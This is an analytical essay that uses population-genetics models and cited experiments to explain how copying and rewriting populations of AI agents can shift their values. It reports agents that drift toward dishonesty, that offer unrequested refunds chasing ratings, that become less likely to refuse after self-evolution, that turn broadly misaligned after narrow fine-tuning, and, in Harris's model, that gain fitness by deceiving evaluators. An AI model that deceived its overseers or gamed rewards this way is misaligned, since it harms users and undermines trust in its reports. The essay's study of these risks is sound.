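A small population drifts quickly in calendar time when its agents are replaced often. The neutral takeover that lasts nine hours among ten agents that each run for an hour would last nine months if each agent ran for a month.

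A regulator who wanted to slow drift could therefore limit the rate of copying as well as the number of agents. Ten agents with a quota of ten new copies a month would go through one generation a month. The quota would slow selection just as much, including any selection against bad variants. It would also slow the build-up of neutral changes if they arise during copying, since fewer copies would mean fewer changes. But if agents change by rewriting their own memories, an agent that lasts longer will change more before anyone copies it, and the number of changes per year may stay the same.

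If a quota limits new copies but nothing caps the number of existing ones, neither the variant nor the ordinary type reaches fixation. Suppose the company starts with ten agents, repeatedly copies one at random, and never shuts any down. Each new copy is a smaller part of the population than the last, so the variant's share changes less and less and settles at a random value between zero and one. A 5% advantage would still help the variant, but very slowly. The ordinary agents would have to multiply about a millionfold before the ratio of variants to ordinary agents doubled.

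### Which agents can replace which

On the ring and the star, a new copy can replace only its parent's neighbours. Both are cases of a more general theory that Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak published in 2005. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) describes how they placed individuals at the points of a network and gave each link a weight that sets how likely a copy of one individual is to replace another. According to their "isothermal theorem", a variant has the same chance of fixation as in an unstructured population if every position in the network is equally exposed to replacement.

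Suppose a company has 100 agents in ten teams of ten. Most new copies replace a teammate of their parent, but a few replace agents in other teams, and all positions are equally exposed to replacement. By the theorem, a variant with a 5% advantage is 4.8 times as likely as a neutral one to take over all 100 agents, the same as if there were no teams. If copies never passed between teams, there would be ten separate populations of ten, and the variant would be only 1.2 times as likely as a neutral one to take over its own team. A cap of ten agents per company therefore wouldn't necessarily make N ten, because companies might copy agents from one another.

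Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, found that the theorem's original proof was incomplete and proved a more general version. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* gives a three-member network that doesn't meet the theorem's condition but still has the standard fixation probability, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The order of events matters more in practice. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2014) showed in *The duality of spatial death-birth and birth-death processes* that the theorem covers variants with a copying advantage only if copying comes first and the new copy then displaces a neighbour. A company at its cap would more naturally shut down an agent first, then replace it with a copy of a neighbour. In that case the theorem holds only for variants that differ in how often the company shuts them down.

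Agents often differ greatly in how likely they are to be copied. Suppose the company keeps one master copy and restores all its other agents from it every night. A variant that arises in an ordinary agent disappears by morning, even if customers prefer it, while one that arises in the master spreads to every agent. If a change is equally likely to begin in any of N agents, including the master, its average chance of fixation is 1/N, regardless of any advantage it has. Restoring agents from the master protects their intended values well as long as nobody alters the master, but a bad edit to it affects the whole fleet at once.

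The protection is much weaker if the master changes often. If the company picks one of its 1000 running agents each night, with probability proportional to fitness, and makes it the new master, the fleet has an effective size of one. A new variant with a 5% advantage is then only 1.05 times as likely as a neutral one to take over, compared with 48 times if the company replaces agents one by one. A variant with a 5% disadvantage is 0.95 times as likely as a neutral one to take over, whereas one-by-one replacement would almost certainly remove it.

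### Traits that travel together

A company that copies a whole agent copies all its traits, including any it doesn't want. Organisms that reproduce without sex also pass on their whole genome, so a neutral or harmful mutation can spread because it happens to share a genome with a useful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and they call the resulting random changes across the population *genetic draft*. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (Neher, 2013) explains that draft can be much stronger than drift because a variant that shares a genome with a useful mutation benefits for many generations. Under drift, a variant that is lucky in one generation may be unlucky in the next.

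In a population of 1000, a slight dishonesty with a fitness of 1/1.05 has practically no chance of taking over on its own. Suppose it arises in an agent that has also just found a shortcut, and that the shortcut makes the company 20% more likely to copy the agent. The agent's fitness is then 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14, and the dishonesty has a one-in-eight chance of spreading to all 1000 agents. In a population of ten, the chance is about one in six. The larger population offers little protection because the company copies whole agents, so the dishonesty is copied along with the shortcut.

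Useful changes also compete with each other. If two agents each find a different shortcut, and the company only ever copies whole agents, the descendants of one will eventually displace those of the other, and a good shortcut will be lost. Biologists call this *clonal interference* and have observed it in bacteria and yeast. Kosheleva and Desai (2013) write in *The Dynamics of Genetic Draft in Rapidly Adapting Populations* that it makes mutation frequencies fluctuate erratically and randomises how long successful mutations take to spread.

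Chance can therefore matter a great deal even in a population too large for drift to have much effect. Neher concludes that in rapidly adapting asexual populations, neutral diversity depends mainly on differences in fitness and only weakly on the number of individuals. Neher would drop the term "effective population size" for such populations, because genetic draft behaves so differently from drift that each quantity of interest would need its own effective size.

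This objection applies mainly to large populations in which useful changes are common. Ten agents with one heritable change per thousand copies will rarely have two new variants at once, so clonal interference should be uncommon. Hitchhiking can still occur, because it requires only one agent with two changes.

Sex weakens genetic draft because it separates useful mutations from their neighbours. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) models each fine-tuned version as having exactly one parent, so fine-tuning is equivalent to asexual reproduction. But developers can also merge models, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* notes that the family graph is then no longer a tree. A simpler remedy for the refund company would be to paste the shortcut into the other agents' prompts, which would spread it without also copying the dishonesty of the agent that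 found it.

### How strongly operators select

A small cap weakens selection only on small differences, which are common in bacteria. Neher cites an estimate that useful mutations in *E. coli* bring an average advantage of about 1%. Developers and customers can select much more strongly. If one version of a refund agent gets noticeably better reviews, a company could copy it far more often than the others.

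The Moran formula gives these chances that a single variant will take over:

| How often the company copies the variant, relative to the rest | Ten agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Two-thirds as often | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| Equally often (neutral) | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1.05 times as often | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 times as often | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Twice as often | 0.50 | 0.57 |

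A variant that the company copies 1.5 times as often as the others has a 0.72 chance of taking over a population of ten agents once it has three copies. With a cap of three, disfavoured variants would take over far more often, but even then the outcome would not be random. At a cap of ten, chance would mainly determine which values survive among those that customers and managers hardly notice.

A strict copying rule can still produce weak selection. Suppose the company always copies whichever of its ten agents closed the most cases that week. If the totals depend mostly on which customers happened to call, a variant with a slightly better method might come first in 10.4% of weeks instead of 10%, giving it a relative fitness of only about 1.05. If an agent that happens to get easy customers keeps them for months, the company will copy it repeatedly even if its method is no better, which lowers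 the effective population size.

A variant can also gain computing power or influence over decisions without gaining copies, and neither a copy cap nor the fixation formula accounts for this.

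## Where heritable changes in values come from and which way they lean

Drift and selection need heritable differences to work on, so ten identical refund agents would keep their values as long as every copy was exact and no agent changed. Unlike living things, software can be copied exactly.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that advanced AI could keep a set of values in force for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their case rests partly on digital error correction, which a rough calculation shows can be very reliable. Suppose an operator keeps nine copies of a one-terabyte model, compares them daily, and lets the majority decide each bit. The operator loses a bit only if at least five copies flip it on the same day. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, that would happen somewhere in the model about once in three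 trillion years.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a bad edit to all nine or changes that the operator makes on purpose. The case for lock-in is simplest if a system keeps its goals in a separate file, because the system could then keep learning while the file stayed the same. Today's language models have no such file, since their values depend on weights, instructions and memory together. The company could freeze the whole agent, but the agent would then learn nothing from its work.

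### Changes that nobody ordered

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that alter themselves through further training, stored memories, new tools or rewritten workflows. In one memory test, a coding agent went through three rounds of software problems and drew strategies from its past attempts. Its weights stayed the same, but with the strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

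Training had a similar effect. Models that trained on data they had generated themselves all became less safe. In the two models tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps of training.

In another example from Shao and colleagues, similar to the refund company, a service agent's memory links refunds with good ratings, and the agent starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for one. The researchers wrote 40 such histories, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated what had scored well before, harming the user or the business. The researchers designed the histories to contain such traps, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real memories mislead agents. But the result shows that an agent can adapt to a reward without anyone copying or removing agents, so a cap on copies can't prevent this adaptation.

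### Whether the changes lean in one direction

Random copying errors would scatter an agent's values in all directions, but training seems to move many values at once, and in similar ways from model to model. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

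Nadaf looked for the cause inside a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, the model had a small set of internal directions that separated a reckless speaker from a careful one, and these directions were much the same in four unrelated subjects. Blocking them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Models that others had trained separately on bad medical, financial and sporting advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the random baseline. Nadaf's own runs did not support the security-course result, since models trained on the "educational" code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the insecure code.

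Other work also finds a common direction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model it examined. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared several models and found that misaligned training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play in all of them, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies across questions, in a pattern they could partly predict from the model's internal activity before training.

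These experiments establish that a narrow change can bring a predictable set of other changes with it. They don't show that heritable changes lean towards bad values in general, because the researchers chose the bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a little training on benign data, even data unrelated to alignment, can reverse the shift. Which way an operator's updates lean on balance depends on what the operator trains on. The results of Shao and colleagues are more worrying in this respect, because their coding agent was only doing ordinary software work.

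A successor can also pick up traits that nobody put in its training data, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model told to love cats produced lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats as well. If the refund company trained new agents on the output of old ones, it might pass on leanings that nobody could see by reading the data.

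Nief and colleagues found this kind of inheritance fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a method called LoRA) but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in half its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Nief and colleagues could not examine how that service works.

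Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random mutation would give the opposite result. If each of two children changed ten of its parent's thousand traits at random, the children would differ from each other in about twenty traits and from the parent in ten. Siblings can be more like each other than like their parent only if they tend to change in the same ways.

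Licences changed in about 15% of inheritances. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences, roughly from restrictive to permissive, matched the direction of 84% of those changes. Languages moved towards English, and a derived model's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. These findings are about descriptions of models and don't directly measure values. The paper calls these directed changes "drifts", but they are closer to what population genetics calls mutation bias, because each is a difference between a parent and its offspring, regardless of how many offspring the parent has.

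### The Price equation

Population geneticists have a standard way of separating change that comes from who gets copied from change that happens between parent and copy. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, devised it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as the percentage of cases in which an agent is not fully truthful, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An agent's relative fitness, w, is the number of descendants it leaves (counting itself if it survives) divided by the population average. Δz is the average difference in z between an agent and its descendants.

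The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term, which Gardner calls the transmission term, is the average change between parent and copy, weighted toward parents that leave more descendants. It includes mutation bias and the effects of memory and retraining.

The next generation's average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since w averages one, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

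The equation follows from definitions alone, so it predicts nothing by itself, and some critics call it vacuous for that reason. Gardner replies that it gives a general definition of selection. Using each agent's expected fitness in the covariance, instead of its actual fitness, separates selection from drift. Drift is then the remaining deviation, which averages zero.

Suppose nine refund agents shade the truth in 2% of cases and one variant does so in 12%, so the average is 3%. The company copies the variant 1.05 times as readily as the others. On average, memory updates also raise each new copy's rate 0.1 percentage points above its parent's, without affecting how readily the company copies it. As before, the next replacement is slightly more likely to add a second copy of the variant (9.4%) than to remove the only one (9.0%), and either outcome moves the average by one point. The selection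 term is therefore 0.0045 points, calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The transmission term is 0.01 points, because the 0.1-point increase applies to a tenth of the population.

Over longer periods, population size affects only one of the two terms, and the effect is large. The second column gives the figures for 1000 agents with the same starting mix.

| Average change in truth-shading, in percentage points | 10 agents | 1000 agents |
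|---|---|---|
| Selection, one generation | +0.042 | +0.046 |
| Transmission, one generation | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Typical size of drift, one generation | 1.3 either way | 0.14 either way |
| Selection, 100 generations | +0.23 | about +8 |
| Transmission, 100 generations | about +10 | about +10 |

In the first generation, selection is nearly as strong among ten agents as among 1000. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) shows that a small population doesn't in itself reduce the expected selection term, and can even increase it if the size of the next generation is uncertain. When that size is fixed, as it is when the population is at its cap, the ordinary Price equation holds with expected fitness.

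A cap weakens selection by removing the differences between agents that selection acts on. In a population of ten, the variant nearly always disappears or takes over within a few dozen generations, after which the covariance is zero until a new variant appears. The transmission term keeps adding a tenth of a point per generation even when all ten agents are alike. Over a hundred generations, or about four days if each agent lasts an hour, it contributes about forty times as much as selection.

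### Harris's model of self-designing AI

The memory updates in that example change values a little at a time, but an AI system that designs its own successor could change them far more at once. Harris (2026) models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a lineage can return to where it started. Harris replaces them with an infinite branching tree of programs, in which each program produces its possible successors with fixed probabilities and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program. Humans control a program's fitness, meaning how much computing power its descendants receive, but not which successors it proposes.

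Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, forming an unbranched chain. The successors can get steadily worse until fitness approaches zero. There is never more than one kind of program to select from, so selection can't prevent the decline, and all the change falls under the transmission term of the Price equation.

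Two further assumptions rule this out. One is that fitness has an upper bound. The other, which Harris calls *η-locking*, is that every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Average fitness then converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach. For the proof, Harris takes any fitness level slightly below that maximum. Each generation, locked programs above that level multiply by more than the level and the rest of the population by at most the level, so the locked programs' share approaches 100%. If fitness has no upper bound, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep reappearing.

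Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of a part from real capability and a part from deceiving human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two independently. Under the same assumptions, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because total fitness can't reach its maximum unless each part does. For example, if capability can add at most 1.0 to fitness and deception at most 0.2, a fully capable and fully deceptive line grows 1.2 times as fast as an equally capable honest one, and is about 9,000 times as numerous after 50 generations. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still game the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

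The proof relies on exact copying, which also makes lock-in plausible. A locked copy preserves a deceptive program as accurately as an honest one.

Harris lists several simplifications in the model, including that programs don't communicate, merge or adapt their designs to what others do. The model also has no drift, because it treats each program's share of the population as a continuous quantity determined exactly by the earlier shares. Even a share of one in a billion can grow without the risk of being lost by chance. Among ten agents, the smallest possible share is a tenth, and one unlucky replacement can eliminate it. If five of the ten were honest and five had the 1.2 advantage from deception, the deceptive line would be certain to take over in Harris's model but would have a 71% chance in the Moran process. A single deceptive agent among nine honest ones would have a 20% chance.

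Harris's results on deception apply only weakly to a small capped population. The unbranched chain applies better, because ten agents with rare mutations are nearly always all alike. Their successors' values then depend mainly on what each agent, or its developer, tends to produce next.

### Mutation bias in small populations

Biologists long regarded mutation as too weak to set the direction of evolution against selection. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, explain why that view fails when evolution waits for new mutations. If one kind of change arises with probability u₁ and has a fixation chance of f₁, and another has u₂ and f₂, the ratio of their takeover rates is

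(u₁/u₂) × (f₁/f₂)

Doubling how often a change arises therefore matters as much as doubling its chance of fixation, meaning its chance of spreading to the whole population. One experiment followed 284 cultures of bacteria as they became resistant to an antibiotic. Among the resistance mutations whose rates were known, some arose 30 times as often as others, while the estimated chance of fixation varied only about twofold. The mutations that became fixed most often were the ones that arose most often, not the fittest.

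A cap brings the ratio of fixation probabilities, f₁/f₂, close to one but doesn't change the ratio of mutation rates, u₁/u₂. Suppose the refund company slightly prefers honesty, so a change towards honesty has a fitness of 1.05 and a change away from it has a fitness of 1/1.05, but memory updates produce the dishonest change twice as often. Among 1000 agents, the company's preference outweighs this bias. Among ten, an honest variant is only 1.55 times as likely to take over as a dishonest one, which isn't enough to offset the two-to-one bias.

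Anthropologists have argued over a similar case. Joseph Henrich proposed that Tasmanians lost complex tools because their population became small and isolated. In his model, which Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, re-examines, everybody learns from the most skilled person, and most copies fall short. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* labels the systematic shortfall α and the random spread of results β. Average skill then changes in each generation by

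β(ln N + 0.577) − α

The shortfall is the same in any population, but the best of 1000 learners will usually be better than the best of ten. If α is four times β, skill grows in a population of 1000 and declines in any population below about 31. The small group loses skill because it has fewer lucky successes to learn from, not because of drift. But here too, a constant copying bias sets the direction of change once selection becomes too weak to offset it.

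Vaesen found that the result holds under a less extreme assumption about how skill varies, but a larger fall in population is then needed to explain the same loss. The historical claim is more doubtful. According to a review of the archaeological record cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanian culture did not become simpler overall. In that study's own experiment with paper planes, designs improved over the generations when participants could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four.

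The refund company could easily mistake a mutation bias for selection. If it ran twenty separate groups of ten agents and most became less truthful, drift alone would be an unlikely explanation, and managers might look for a reward for dishonesty that didn't exist. They could check by choosing agents to copy at random, as in the neutral condition of one simulated-market study. If truthfulness still fell in most of the groups, the cause would have to be how the agents change, and altering the rule for copying them wouldn't stop the decline.

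## Experiments in which language-model agents are replaced by altered copies

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the refund company's situation. They kept each population at 20 agents for 25 rounds, removing some agents and replacing them with altered copies of others. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, they all had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each time.

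Each agent started with 1000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the *accuracy condition*, a wrong answer also cost it 500. In the *token condition*, errors carried no penalty, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt. Claude could add, drop or change instructions. The *neutral condition* had no money, and each round the researchers removed two agents at random and picked the parents at random.

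The agents had no access to the payment rule, feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. A population could therefore adapt to the market's rules only through differences in which prompts survived and were copied.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
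| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Replacements per run | about 19 | about 49 | about 48 |
| Founders with descendants in the last round | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The payments explain why the two markets replaced agents at such different rates. A founder lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy condition if it was right 37% of the time, and 209 in the token condition if it wrote 309 tokens. In either case, it would typically go bankrupt after about five rounds. By the last round, the average agent was gaining 70 units a round in the accuracy condition but still losing 60 in the token condition, so selection for even shorter answers was continuing when the experiment ended.

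Accuracy fell in the token condition even though it neither rewarded nor punished wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Selection for low token use therefore also selected for lower accuracy, and late prompts in this condition contained instructions such as "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation".

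The refund company could stop a harmful change from hitchhiking with a useful one by copying only the useful change. But in the token condition, a single instruction made the agent both cheaper to run and less accurate, so no method of copying could separate the two effects. Arithmetic accuracy is not really a value, but a company that copied its cheapest refund agents might similarly lose their habit of checking a customer's story.

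### What the neutral condition adds

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it. Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for having run 12 significance tests, which raised the p-value for this change from 0.039 to 0.117. They therefore treat the increase as not statistically significant, but acknowledge that they can't rule out some mutation bias.

With only ten runs, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no change. Drift would raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others, but the reported test statistic implies that accuracy fell in at most two of the ten. A bias in the rewriting step towards longer and more careful prompts seems a likelier explanation than drift. Every agent in a run faced the same problem in a given round, so easier problems in the last round could also have raised accuracy. This doesn't affect comparisons between the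 three conditions, because the researchers gave them all the same sets of problems.

Those comparisons are the best evidence of selection. In the last round, agents in the token condition were significantly less accurate than agents in the neutral condition and used significantly fewer tokens. Agents in the accuracy condition were significantly more accurate than the neutral agents (94% against 67%) but didn't use significantly more tokens. The researchers could therefore attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy condition.

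The 57-point gain in the accuracy condition can't all be credited to selection, because it shrinks to 27 points when compared with the neutral agents. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the neutral runs had about two and a half times as many replacements, which gave any bias in the rewriting more chances to act. In the token condition, selection worked against the apparent bias and was much stronger.

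In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) isolated the effect of rewriting by language models. They had a model alter a small program for steering an agent around a grid, then alter the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid change. This amounts to a population of one, so there are no differences between agents for selection or drift to act on. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared, and the chains often repeated in short cycles. The speed of convergence varied with the model and the wording of the instruction, but the chains converged across the models and wordings tested.

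A conventional method, which replaces a random piece of the program with a random new one, did not converge to a similar degree. So even an open-ended instruction to vary a text can produce mutations that favour some results over others. Gurkan and colleagues measured the form of programs, not what they did, so their result doesn't establish that rewriting makes prompts better at arithmetic. But it makes a bias in the market experiment more plausible. It also means that separate populations could end up alike without selection if the same model rewrites all their prompts.

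### How many founders drift would leave

Each new agent in the market experiment had exactly one parent, so the researchers could trace every agent back to one of the 20 founders. *The Evolving Moran Genealogy* (Wirtz and Wiehe, 2018) studies family trees in the neutral Moran process, which gives a baseline for the lineage counts.

The baseline is easiest to work out backwards. Take the 20 agents alive at the end and trace their ancestry. Two lines merge when they reach a shared parent, and in a Moran population each pair of lines merges at the same rate, as *The tree length of an evolving coalescent* (2009) explains. While k lines remain there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so merging is fast at first and slow near the end. If the same agent may be both copied and removed, the average number of replacements needed to go from k lines to k − 1 is

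N²/(k(k − 1))

In a population of 20 agents, going from 20 lines of descent to six takes about 47 replacements, while going from two lines to one takes 200. The whole process, from 20 lines to one, takes N(N − 1) replacements, where N is the number of agents, or 380 in this case.

Drift should leave about six founders with surviving descendants after the 48 replacements of a neutral run, close to the average of 6.7 that Pilgrim and colleagues counted. The token condition had almost the same number of replacements, but an average of only 1.3 founders had surviving descendants, and in eight of the ten runs the whole population descended from one founder. Drift alone would produce a single-founder population in fewer than one run in a thousand.

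The accuracy condition looks much closer to neutral, with 5.1 founders, but it had only about 19 replacements per run. Drift alone would have left about ten founders after that many replacements, so copying was again much more uneven than expected by chance. A low founder count doesn't prove that the favoured agents had better prompts, because an agent that made an early profit by luck could also have had many copies. The evidence linking success to the prompts comes from comparing accuracy and token use with the neutral runs.

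The experiment ran for 25 rounds, but a neutral run would have needed about 190 for only one founder's line to remain. The experiment therefore shows the early part of drift, when several founding prompts still have descendants. Later, each neutral population would descend from one founder picked by chance, and that founder's peculiarities would have spread throughout it. Populations might then differ widely from one another, unless the rewriting step kept moving their prompts back towards the same forms.

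Selection outweighed chance among these 20 agents because it was very strong. Only the five most profitable agents in the two markets could be copied, so an agent that stayed in that group was four times as likely as the average agent to be copied at each replacement. In a population of 20, an advantage of only about 5% is enough for selection to start to outweigh chance. A cap of 20 would do little to protect values from a market that removes unprofitable agents and copies the best quarter of the rest.

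The experiment can't show how a tighter cap would change this, because every population had 20 agents. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) varied the number from 2 to 32, but its agents learned names from one another and were never replaced. The 20-agent experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. They present the results as a demonstration that such evolution can happen, which doesn't require typical conditions.

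### An earlier experiment without a neutral condition

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) followed 12 agents at a time over ten generations in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. The agents played the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and a partner receives twice that amount. All players gain if everyone gives, but each does better in the short run by keeping its resources and accepting gifts. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how its partner had recently treated others.

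After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models, all now long superseded. On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups made weak gains that often collapsed. Resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs, though the absolute declines were tiny.

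Cooperation took hold in three of the five Claude runs and failed in two, a split that the average doesn't show. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold below which a group is bound to end up uncooperative. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but if there is one, chance had its main effect at the start, in the strategies that 12 agents happened to write, and the game then amplified the difference. In neutral drift, by contrast, an early lead does not tend to grow or shrink.

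The researchers considered three reasons why Claude did better. Its first generation might have been more generous, its strategies might have been better at punishing free riders, or its new agents might have written more generous strategies than the ones they had read. The data fit the third explanation, a mutation bias. In the best run for each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The researchers wrote that a rigorous test would have to compare new agents' strategies while keeping the rest of the population fixed.

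A neutral condition, with survivors chosen at random, would also have shown whether cooperation rose because of how Claude revises strategies or because cooperative strategies were more successful in the game. A second problem was that the agents knew they should maximise their resources and that the best half would survive, so they could reason their way to a better strategy. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems, and say they included a neutral condition because that control had been missing.

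### Selection among one model's own answers

A company can also select among a single model's answers and train the model on the winners, without copying or removing any agent. An independent researcher tried this in a five-week project in 2026, using two small open-weight models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The researcher first trained the models either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt. A judge, usually another language model, compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it rated highest. The researcher then trained the model on those two.

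The researcher scored the value in question from 0 to 1, for example by the share of answers that chose the gamble. Two measurements were enough to forecast how it would change. One was the spread of the six candidates, given by the standard deviation of their scores. The other was the agreement between the judge's preferences and the value, given by their correlation. The forecast was

average of the kept answers − average of all six ≈ spread × agreement

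With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers would score 0.15 higher than the full set. After training, the model's own score moved to roughly the average of the answers it had trained on. The formula, spread times agreement, is a simple case of the selection term in the Price equation. It has no extra factor because the best two of six draws from a bell curve average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one.

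Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement explained about 80% of the variation in the difference between kept and available answers. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final score with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.43 for a forecast of no change. When the researcher added random noise of the size seen in the data, the simulated runs scattered about as widely as the real ones. About 89% of the real final scores fell inside bands that should have held 80%, so the bands were slightly too wide.

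Most of the remaining error came from changes in the judge's agreement during a run. As training changed the available answers, a judge that had favoured risky answers could come to favour cautious ones, or the reverse. For this reason, in one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, some went up and others went down. As in the Donor Game, small early accidents seem to have changed the direction of selection. Adding more agents would not necessarily prevent that, since the accident happens within one model's training.

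When all six candidates scored alike, the judge had no differences to select on and the value stopped changing, much as selection stops in a population of ten once all the agents are the same. Adding answers from the original model made the scores vary again, and selection resumed. In another run, a very risk-seeking model became less so after the judge was replaced with one that always preferred the less risky answer. The researcher tried each intervention only once. The loops were short and the models small, so the formula may not hold as well for frontier models or for values that are harder to score.

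### Telling drift from selection in a record of changes

An operator who has only a record of how common a variant was at different times could try the *frequency increment test*. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013) introduced it in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*. Suppose the variant's share goes from q₁ to q₂ over t generations. The test rescales the change to

Y = (q₂ − q₁)/√(2q₁(1 − q₁)t)

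The part under the root adjusts for drift causing larger changes over longer gaps and when both types are common. Under drift alone, the values of Y have an average of zero and a variance of 1/N. Selection pushes the average away from zero. A standard t-test then checks whether the average is further from zero than the scatter of the values would explain, so the observer doesn't need to know N.

Suppose an auditor checks a large fleet five times, ten generations apart, and finds the variant in 20%, 25%, 33%, 38% and 46% of the agents. The four changes are all upward and similar in size once rescaled, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. Drift is therefore an unlikely explanation. If the checks had found 20%, 35%, 28%, 50% and 46%, the overall gain would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.4, because a population that fluctuates this much could easily gain that much by chance.

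The test's best-known use outside biology is in the study of language. In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016), an early version of a 2017 *Nature* paper, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied it to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses over 200 years. They could reject drift for only six. In four of those, the irregular form was gaining, as with "snuck" over "sneaked", although linguists had generally expected verbs to become regular. Among verbs whose changes were consistent with drift, the forms of rarer verbs fluctuated more, as genetic variants do in smaller populations.

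Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* and found the same overall pattern, but the results for individual verbs were much less stable. Researchers have to group texts into periods before they can calculate shares, and many verbs switched between "drift" and "selection" depending on how long the periods were. Only four verbs showed signs of selection under most groupings. In simulations without selection, using fewer periods also produced more false positives, probably because it smooths out the noise.

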